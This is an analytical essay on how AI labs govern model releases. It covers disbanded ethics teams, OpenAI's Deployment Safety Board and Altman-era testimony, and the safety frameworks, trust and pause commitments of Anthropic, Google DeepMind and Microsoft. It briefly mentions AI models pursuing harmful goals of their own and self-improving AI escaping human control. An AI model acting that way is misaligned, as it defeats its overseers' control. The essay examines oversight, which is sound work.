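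By contrast, closing Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI would have required changing the company's rules or finding other people to review sensitive projects. The Office also worked on public policy and regulation, which fits Ahlawat and colleagues' finding that product teams listened when the law was involved.

A role in a formal procedure may not be enough to keep a team together. Google split up its Responsible Innovation team even though the team had reviewed hundreds of projects and sat within the company's compliance office. Google reassigned the staff and said that the reviews would continue, so a required procedure may protect the work better than it protects the people doing it or their independence. Google has not published enough about the later reviews for outsiders to tell whether they were as strict.

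This is a small group of cases, and journalists are more likely to report a team's closure than its continued existence. The effect of a team's powers is also hard to separate from the effect of senior executives' support. Leaders who value a team may give it a rulebook and a compulsory procedure and also spare it from cuts. In that case, the rulebook would be more a sign of the team's security than its cause.

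### The companies' explanations

General layoffs explain much of what happened at Twitter, which was in financial trouble and lost about half of its staff, but Musk still had to choose whom to keep. At Microsoft, layoffs explain the March closure better than the October reorganisation. The team's last seven members lost their jobs in the 10,000 layoffs that Microsoft announced in January 2023, which affected less than 5% of its employees. Most of the original team had already moved, which Montgomery attributed to pressure to release products. Meta and Google had each announced more than 10,000 job cuts by the end of January 2023 but broke up their teams much later, mainly by reassigning people.

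Hard times can weaken a team without removing it. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees lost their jobs before or after taking part, and others found that product teams that had once helped them no longer had time. One company laid off a senior person in AI ethics and informally asked the interviewee to continue some of the work as a volunteer. The company evidently still saw some value in the work but would no longer pay a full-time salary for it.

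Duplication is a plausible reason for the closure at Microsoft, where Platformer counted three remaining groups working on responsible AI. Rules, research and design advice can look like the same work from the outside. Former members disagreed that their work was duplicated, because they had been turning the Office's rules into decisions about particular products. Microsoft could have answered them by showing who took over that task for Bing Image Creator and similar products. Crampton's account of staff moving into design teams partly answers them, but it doesn't show how much time those staff kept for ethics or whether anyone listened to them.

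The companies' best argument is that the work belongs in product teams. Moving it there addresses some of the problems that the interviewees complained about most. A specialist who sits with the engineers hears about a project early, can get access to the system and does not need to be invited. Deng and colleagues also found that responsible-AI work lasts longer when it is part of ordinary development than when it runs alongside it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the move should raise *e*, the chance that the specialist knows enough to make a useful proposal.

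The drawback is that the specialist may now work for the person who wants to launch. A central team could at least take a disagreement to executives outside the product group, while a lone specialist may have to go over their own manager's head. The pressure Montgomery described came from the top of the company, so it would have reached the product teams too. Moving the work into those teams to gain speed could easily mean that people find problems earlier but have less chance of delaying a release to fix them.

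A company could better support the argument by publishing how many of the transferred people still spend most of their time on safety or ethics a year later, whom they report to, and how often it has delayed a product for them. Microsoft, Meta and Google did not publish such figures when they made these changes. Readers therefore cannot tell from the announcements alone whether the changes improved the work or gradually ended it.

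In September 2026, Google was due to move a responsibility team of about 90 people the other way, from Google DeepMind, which builds its models, to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Those fears are reasonable if such a team needs to be close to the engineers to be effective.

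## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board and early safety teams, 2022–2024

While Microsoft was cutting its ethics and society team, it shared another review body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), with OpenAI, whose models it was rushing into its products. The DSB had formal power over releases, which the ethics team lacked. OpenAI also had two staffed safety teams without that power, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and closed both in 2024.

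Some of the best evidence about the board comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who by then ran a competitor, xAI, argued that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers had a reason to focus on occasions when Altman seemed to put speed ahead of safety.

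### What the board had to approve

Both companies described the board in papers for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability. The board had no authority over whether to train them. GPT-4 was the first release above that level.

According to Microsoft, it and OpenAI had set the thresholds together, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff from both companies documented how they had found, measured and reduced the model's risks. Microsoft then did its own review of each product built on the model.

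On paper, the board's review was compulsory and it could veto a deployment. But the companies did not explain what the thresholds were, how the board voted or who could overrule it, and they do not appear to have published its membership. Senior people from both companies presumably sat on it. If each company had half the votes, either could have blocked the other. If the two chief executives settled ties, the board would have been close to advisory in the most important cases.

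The trigger also left out some important releases. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 on an older, weaker model than GPT-4, so it apparently did not need the board's approval. A threshold based on a model's capability can miss a product whose main risk comes from suddenly reaching millions of people.

### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the New York Times, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

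Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw initially denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. His account is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own paper, which dates the board's processes to 2021, although the same people may have met under another name at first.

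In February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". This does not contradict Kokotajlo's account, since Microsoft could have added a newer model to the test two years later.

Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, but the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey reached the same conclusion in a book about OpenAI, which the newspaper excerpted in 2025. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises her account. Microsoft released the test without the joint board's approval, and one of OpenAI's independent directors heard about it from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had attended that meeting without mentioning the test. Hagey and Kokotajlo may have relied on some of the same people, but the test very likely used a version of GPT-4 and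 lacked the reviewers' approval.

A trial in one country probably did limited damage, but it was still a serious failure for the board. Nobody can know a model is harmless before someone reviews it, and a product team that skips a review without consequences may well do so again.

Before Microsoft's wider launch in early 2023, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting GPT-4 into Bing so soon, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. If the reviewers could bind either company, OpenAI's representatives could have backed that warning by withholding approval. According to Shaw, the reviewers approved the launch, which would mean OpenAI's members either voted for it despite the warning or lacked the votes to prevent it. They also had a strong reason to avoid a conflict, since Microsoft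 invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied its computing power.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the DSB, could fire Altman but depended on him and his staff to tell it what the company was doing. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Musk's companies, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

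According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee, the DSB, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later found that it had approved only one.

Altman may have been mistaken, or may have treated a friendly discussion as an approval. Hagey's account does show one advantage of requiring formal approval, which is that a director can check whether it was given. Toner could therefore find out whether Altman's statement was true. A director would struggle to disprove an executive's description of ordinary advice, because advice can be described in many ways.

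The incident is also the only known evidence that the DSB ever held anything back. Its members may have rejected the other two enhancements or not yet reviewed them. It is unclear whether OpenAI released them anyway.

In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *OpenAI #12*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that they did so because of his dishonesty, not a dispute over AI safety. The two reasons are hard to separate, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust the chief executive's account of the safety reviews. Natasha McCauley, who voted to fire him, testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California.

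Altman returned as chief executive within days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit. The directors had the formal authority to remove him, but they could not make the removal last. Resignations from Axon's ethics board had put pressure on that company's chief executive, whereas the threat of resignations at OpenAI worked in Altman's favor.

### Murati's call to the lawyer

The most detailed evidence about the DSB comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. The court saw her video deposition on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No."

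Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's. She had the board review the model as a precaution. Windows Central, following Hagey, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

This is much better evidence than the reports about India, because Murati was describing her own conversations under oath. Hagey also reported that a screenshot, apparently from Murati's Slack messages, showed Altman making the claim about the lawyers. Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she might gain from damage to OpenAI's reputation. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, which makes hostility a less likely motive. Even if her testimony is accurate, Altman may have misunderstood what a lawyer told him.

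Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a more damaging version, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Molo described this version to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The principle is sound, but the premise is contradicted by the testimony of Murati, who had arranged the review.

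### The replies and the verdict

Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he described "misunderstandings" with the directors, denied trying to deceive them and said he was not aware of some of the accusations. These general answers do not explain why he told Murati that the lawyers had exempted the model.

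OpenAI's replies were general too. In 2024 it told Kokotajlo that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". At the trial Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, testified that the company was deeply committed to safety. He also acknowledged having held more than $10 million of its shares. Microsoft's witnesses mostly defended its investment, arguing that Microsoft had looked carefully and found no agreement with Musk that would have prevented it.

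The nine-member jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge had said she would very likely follow it. The jurors had to decide whether OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati or whether Microsoft skipped a review in India.

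### The rule and the person who insisted on it

According to Murati, Altman told her that the lawyers had exempted the model from DSB review, which suggests that he thought he needed a reason to skip it. At companies where consulting the ethics team was optional, an executive could skip it without giving a reason that anyone could check. Because OpenAI required the review, Murati had a specific claim to check and a good reason to insist.

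But the rule would probably have failed without Murati. A junior employee might have accepted the chief executive's word, or been afraid to ask the general counsel whether it was true. Murati was senior enough to ask, and she had enough control over the release to act on the answer. The same requirement seems to have achieved nothing in India, where Microsoft's staff controlled the release and no senior person at either company is known to have insisted on a review before it began.

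The board's power therefore seems to have depended more on Murati than on the rule, though two episodes are too few to establish this firmly. This made its power fragile, because Altman outranked her and, once she left in 2024, there was no guarantee that her successors would be as stubborn.

University review boards depend less on any one person's courage. If a dean wrongly claims that a study is exempt, the researchers risk trouble with a federal regulator that can inspect the records. No outside authority checked the DSB's approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft could have strengthened the rule themselves, for example by requiring lawyers to send any exemption directly to the board in writing. They could also have set up their servers to block a new model until the board's members approved it. An executive could still have ordered engineers to remove this restriction, but more people would have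 known about it.

Even a mandatory review may have little effect. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. Murati secured a review of GPT-4 Turbo, but there is no sign that the review changed or delayed the model.

### Superalignment and its 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, partly by building an AI system that could do this research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. It was a research team and could not block a release.

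Its main attraction was a promise of computing power. In the paper for the UK summit, OpenAI wrote that it planned to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to this work. Modern AI research needs large numbers of expensive chips, and OpenAI's product teams wanted the same ones.

The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, not a fifth of what it acquired later. If the company had secured 100,000 chips by June 2023 and had 300,000 two years later, the team's share would still be 20,000, less than 7% of the new total.

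The paper also gave no delivery schedule. Equal monthly amounts of computing power over four years would have given the team about a fifth of its total by May 2024. But if OpenAI had meant to provide most of it in the final year, the team could have received almost nothing by then, and no one could have proved that the company had broken its promise.

Leike and Sutskever left that month. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said he had concluded that management did not intend to give his team the promised resources. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported separately that the team never got the promised 20%. OpenAI has not published figures for what it provided, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

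OpenAI's defence was similar to Microsoft's a year earlier. In a safety update that May, OpenAI wrote that safety work had "always happened across OpenAI" and that its investment would only increase. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that within weeks OpenAI also formed a Safety and Security Committee of its directors. More safety work by other teams might have been a reasonable substitute for Superalignment, but OpenAI could have supported that claim by showing how much computing power those teams received.

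More people left over the summer. Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of OpenAI, estimated that by August nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

### Why nobody could enforce the promise

As with DeepMind's ethics board, nobody was well placed to sue. Researchers who had joined the team because of the promised 20% of computing power would have had to sue their own employer over a plan with no schedule. The board could have ordered Altman to deliver the computing power, and Sutskever was a director until November 2023. He lost his seat after the attempt to remove Altman, so the team no longer had a leader on the board.

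The remaining option was resignation, and Leike resigned very publicly. But while Axon had lost little by pausing its Taser drone, OpenAI would have had to take valuable chips away from research or products it wanted to pursue. It issued statements and closed the team instead.

A promise like this is generally more reliable the more the company would suffer from breaking it. The harm is mainly embarrassment and lost staff, and it may stay about the same while the promised resource becomes more valuable. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI had far more profitable uses for its chips, so the promise became harder to keep just as the team needed it most.

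A small team may not be able to make good use of a fifth of a large company's chips, and a company that learns this should be able to reassign them. But Leike evidently believed his team needed more than it was getting, and OpenAI could have published its reasons for changing the plan.

A company can strengthen such a promise by handing over control of the resource at the start. DeepMind Health's reviewers had a small budget they could spend without asking the company. OpenAI could similarly have reserved chips that only Superalignment's leaders could assign, and asked an outside auditor to report each quarter on how many hours the team had used them. Managers could still have taken the chips back, but the auditor's next report would have shown it.

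### The end of AGI Readiness

OpenAI made no comparable promise of computing power to its AGI Readiness team. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The team studied the risks of such systems and how to reduce them. It was particularly worried about a few companies controlling too much of the technology, according to Rosie Campbell, a former member who testified at the trial.

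Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after six years and that OpenAI was breaking up the team. In a public post, he wrote that he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. He thought it reasonable for a company to restrict some publications, and had helped to write OpenAI's rules on this, but wrote that "the constraints have become too much". He added that he had already told executives and directors much of what he thought they needed to do.

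Fortune (2024) noted that others had faced similar trouble. Altman had criticised Toner, then a director, for co-writing an AI safety paper that was implicitly critical of OpenAI. Limits on publication reduced the team's influence outside the company, as they had for Google's ethical AI researchers.

Brundage left on good terms, and OpenAI offered to support his later work. It is unclear whether he left because OpenAI was closing the team or OpenAI closed the team because he was leaving. No rule required OpenAI to appoint a successor. Brundage described the work as unfinished, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

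The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team. The other members joined other teams or left. Campbell testified that she could have looked for another job inside OpenAI but did not see one that would let her do the work she wanted, so she resigned.

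## Who decides on a release under the labs' safety frameworks, 2023–2026

OpenAI and Microsoft never published the thresholds that sent a model to the Deployment Safety Board. Frontier labs have since become more open about their rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document that ties a model's dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. Outsiders can now compare who is supposed to approve a model at each lab, but they will find it much harder to learn whether anyone has ever refused to approve one.

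### Advice on designing a review board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the task into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making process and resources. The paper is mainly for companies building the most advanced systems.

A board could do any of six jobs, from advising the directors on strategy to serving as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider a model's release one of the most important points to intervene. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes, which would be especially dangerous if the board had time only for a quick check.

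A staff committee has better information, while an outside board is more independent and, if it has its own legal identity, can hold the company to a contract. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, is an elaborate example of an outside board. Meta pays several years of funding in advance into a trust, which funds a separate company that pays the members. The board's budget was $20 million a year, while DeepMind Health's reviewers had started with £50,000.

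Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. DeepMind Health had instead taken the final say over new reviewers. Members also need time. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year, and none of the outside boards in the paper seems to have required full-time work. That may be enough time for general advice, but it is hardly enough for a lab that releases several models a year with long, technical test results.

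### Should a board's decisions be binding?

Schuett and colleagues expect a board to reduce risk more if its decisions are binding. Such a board would also be a more credible sign that the company is serious. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this, since an advisory committee has the least influence over the launches that matter most to executives.

There are several arguments against it. Few companies would agree to give up so much power, and the law may limit how much they can transfer. A powerful board could also make bad decisions, so it would need oversight too. And outsiders who know less than the lab's staff might block a useful product or approve a dangerous one.

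A company might go ahead with a release even after a binding decision against it. It is very hard to give a board of employees legally enforceable power over their employer. A company can sign a contract with an outside board, but if it ignores the board's decision, the worst legal consequence is having to pay money. If a release is valuable enough, neither a fixed penalty nor resignations and bad press would deter the company.

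One compromise would let the company's directors overrule the ethics board if they reach at least as large a majority. If the ethics board voted 8 to 2 (80%) against a release, a seven-member board of directors would need six votes to go ahead, because five would be only 71%. This would discourage casual overruling while leaving the directors responsible for the company.

The board's voting rule also matters because it determines what happens when members can't agree. If a release needs the board's approval, as under a rule like the one for university review boards, a deadlock stops it. If a release goes ahead unless the board votes to object, a deadlock lets it through. Requiring a large majority therefore makes releases harder under an approval rule and easier under an objection rule.

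### An ally for the directors

Directors usually work part-time and depend on management for information. Schuett has argued that AI labs should therefore have an internal audit team that checks whether the company's risk management works in practice and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it checks. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to provide the most objective information about a company. An ethics board that reviewed the same practices would add little at a lab that already has internal auditors.

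In 2022, an audit team could have told OpenAI's directors about Microsoft's unapproved test in India and checked what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. But auditors who can judge safety tests are scarce, and an audit would have achieved little unless the directors were willing and able to act on it.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI created a Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. It moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. OpenAI did not publicly announce Mądry's move, and Candela's became known through his LinkedIn page. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who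 was empowered at all".

OpenAI then spread the preparedness work across several teams and put its governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of employees. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired it. A spokesperson said the leadership would rotate in one-year terms to combine continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives".

Rotation also has a drawback, because a chair who will return to ordinary work within a year may not want to make enemies of the executives whose launches she is assessing. Agarwal did appear to have much influence over routine matters, since the spokesperson said she made all the evaluation calls about which safeguards were necessary.

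Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board of directors, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees this work, can reverse the decision. In the terms used for earlier bodies, the SAG is advisory. OpenAI did not name the group's members in the framework. A former employee complained to Obsolete of never being able to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it, because safety procedures had been so "siloed".

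OpenAI's classification of a product can also affect how much outsiders learn about it. In April 2025 the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". It had released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a report that called the tool a frontier model. Also in April, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a description the company disputed. None of this proves that the SAG failed to review these products, but there is no public record of the group recommending against a release, or of Altman overruling it.

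### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Before its merger with Google's main AI research group in 2023, DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee. The committee oversaw the company's human rights policy and played a key part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Schuett and colleagues. They thought its members were probably employees with other jobs.

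Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 requires "appropriate" governance bodies to approve the company's response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold. It lists DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples, but does not require approval from any particular one. Google has not reported how these councils vote or whether they have refused anything. In April 2025 it had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people then considered the most capable model available, so outsiders could not check what the councils had known when Google released it.

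Microsoft has made a stronger promise than most labs. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a framework that requires further review before deployment of any model with a high or critical risk in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can. There is no sign that Microsoft has yet had to use this rule, and it judges for itself whether it has sufficiently reduced a risk.

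Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions. It can order Facebook to restore a post, but it doesn't approve AI models. Restoring one post has very little effect on Meta's business, which may explain why the company gave the board this power.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic describes its decisions in more detail than the other labs do. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the safety work has enough resources, and receives reports of breaches.

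Anthropic's own policy mandates the officer's post but sets no appointment procedure or fixed term. It also lacks the protection from dismissal that EU law gives to data protection officers. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is better placed than most employees to argue with the chief executive, but Kaplan may have to slow down his own research.

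A decision goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the dangers of its models and draft a Risk Report.
2. Other employees, and usually some outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft.
3. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it.
4. They send the report, their decisions and the employees' comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors.

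The directors and trustees therefore usually hear about a decision after it has been made. But both the board and the trust must approve the report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in it. This is Anthropic's term for arguing that a model is acceptable because competitors' models already create much of the same danger. The chief executive and the RSO control the report, though, so they have a lot of influence over how large a role the argument appears to play.

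The policy also does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. If both must approve, the RSO has a veto. The chief executive could presumably replace the RSO with someone more agreeable, although a sudden replacement would be hard to hide from staff. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, and employees can report a breach by the RSO to a member of the board.

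Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, so staff may already be using a dangerous model by the time outsiders learn of it.

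Anthropic does some of what an internal audit would do. The directors receive quarterly updates on reported breaches, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible. Outside experts must sometimes examine the substance of a Risk Report, though their comments may arrive after the decision. This review is required if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

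The published reports are nonetheless substantial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 has more than 60 pages on the danger that the company's models might pursue harmful goals of their own, and it includes a review of that assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. The report reveals much more about Anthropic's reasoning than about which employees disagreed with it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
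|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer and internal experts | Several internal councils | Internal reviewers |
| Who appoints them | Presumably management | Not stated | Presumably management | Presumably management |
| What must reach them | Models that may have dangerous capabilities | Regular Risk Reports and the decisions that follow from them | Plans for models that reach a warning threshold | Models with high or critical risk |
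| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and RSO; sometimes the board and trust too | "Appropriate" councils | Senior executives |
| Who can overrule | Board of directors | Presumably the board of directors | Presumably Google's chief executive | Presumably the chief executive |
| Duty to publish an overruling | None known | None known | None known | None known |

Every lab's reviewers are insiders, and no lab is known to have promised to tell the public when an executive overrules them.

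### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to an outside check. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their successors for one-year terms. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined them in October 2026, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

The trust's main power is the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and had not been replaced by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. The chief executive normally breaks a tie. If the two groups had disagreed over a release, the vacancy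 would have let Amodei win a vote that the trust's directors would otherwise have won 4–3.

Directors don't always vote with the people who elected them, so this may never have mattered. But it was an avoidable weakness.

Other limits are harder to judge. When loops wrote, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement. The trust agreement presumably lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, and the voting agreement could restrict whom the trustees may choose as directors.

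Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the plan it filed in October gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while the trust would still elect most of the board. New investors would therefore find it equally hard to force the company to speed up model releases or to slow them down.

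The trustees can only object to what they know about. In April 2026 Anthropic gave them the right to regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these changes should raise the chance that the trustees are informed enough to use their authority. They don't let the trustees stop a release directly, except when the case for the release relies heavily on marginal risk.

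### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop training or deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptably low. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped this implied commitment. For example, it made stronger security against model theft by governments a recommendation for the whole industry instead of something Anthropic would do alone.

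Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing the rule. First, if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Second, the old rule discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

There is some evidence for the second reason. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic revised the definition of the higher threshold in April and again in July. These changes may have been honest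 attempts to define something difficult, but each time Anthropic was deciding the meaning of a rule intended to restrain it.

The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding. They had already thought Anthropic probably wouldn't pause.

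Anthropic had already adjusted its requirements in May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the people its security had to stop. It argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from members of the public misusing a model, not from employees stealing one. This may be right, but a company usually loses much less money by changing a requirement than by delaying a product to meet it.

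Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the February rewrite but later became more positive. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would break, and they valued the new Risk Reports. They also worried that other labs would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement that the directors approve the most capable models. Either would have been a small burden, and version 3.4 includes neither.

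Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate most AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. The delay would last until it could make a strong case that the model is safe, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Both conditions will be hard to meet, because labs know little about each other's unreleased models. In April the company clarified that it was free to pause in other circumstances too.

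### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and many prominent academics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Anthropic's shares went on sale the next day, and the sale raised more than $81 billion. The statement accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It said Anthropic used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

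The accusation that Anthropic weakened its pledges is largely correct. The word "quietly" is less fair, since Anthropic published the new policy with an explanation and a list of changes. The signatories included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, known for his work on who should control decisions that a contract leaves open. They also included people from rival AI businesses, who had something to gain from damaging Anthropic's reputation, and campaigners who want all such companies to stop. The short statement does not identify which pledges they meant.

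Amodei has defended Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract the same staff and customers. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. He also argued that a company could set a good example from second place, without pushing everyone to build more powerful systems sooner.

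### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. During the delay, the company would improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

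Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace by early September, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September. These are among the clearest known cases of a frontier lab holding back its most important work. No comparable delay by Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta under their frameworks is publicly known.

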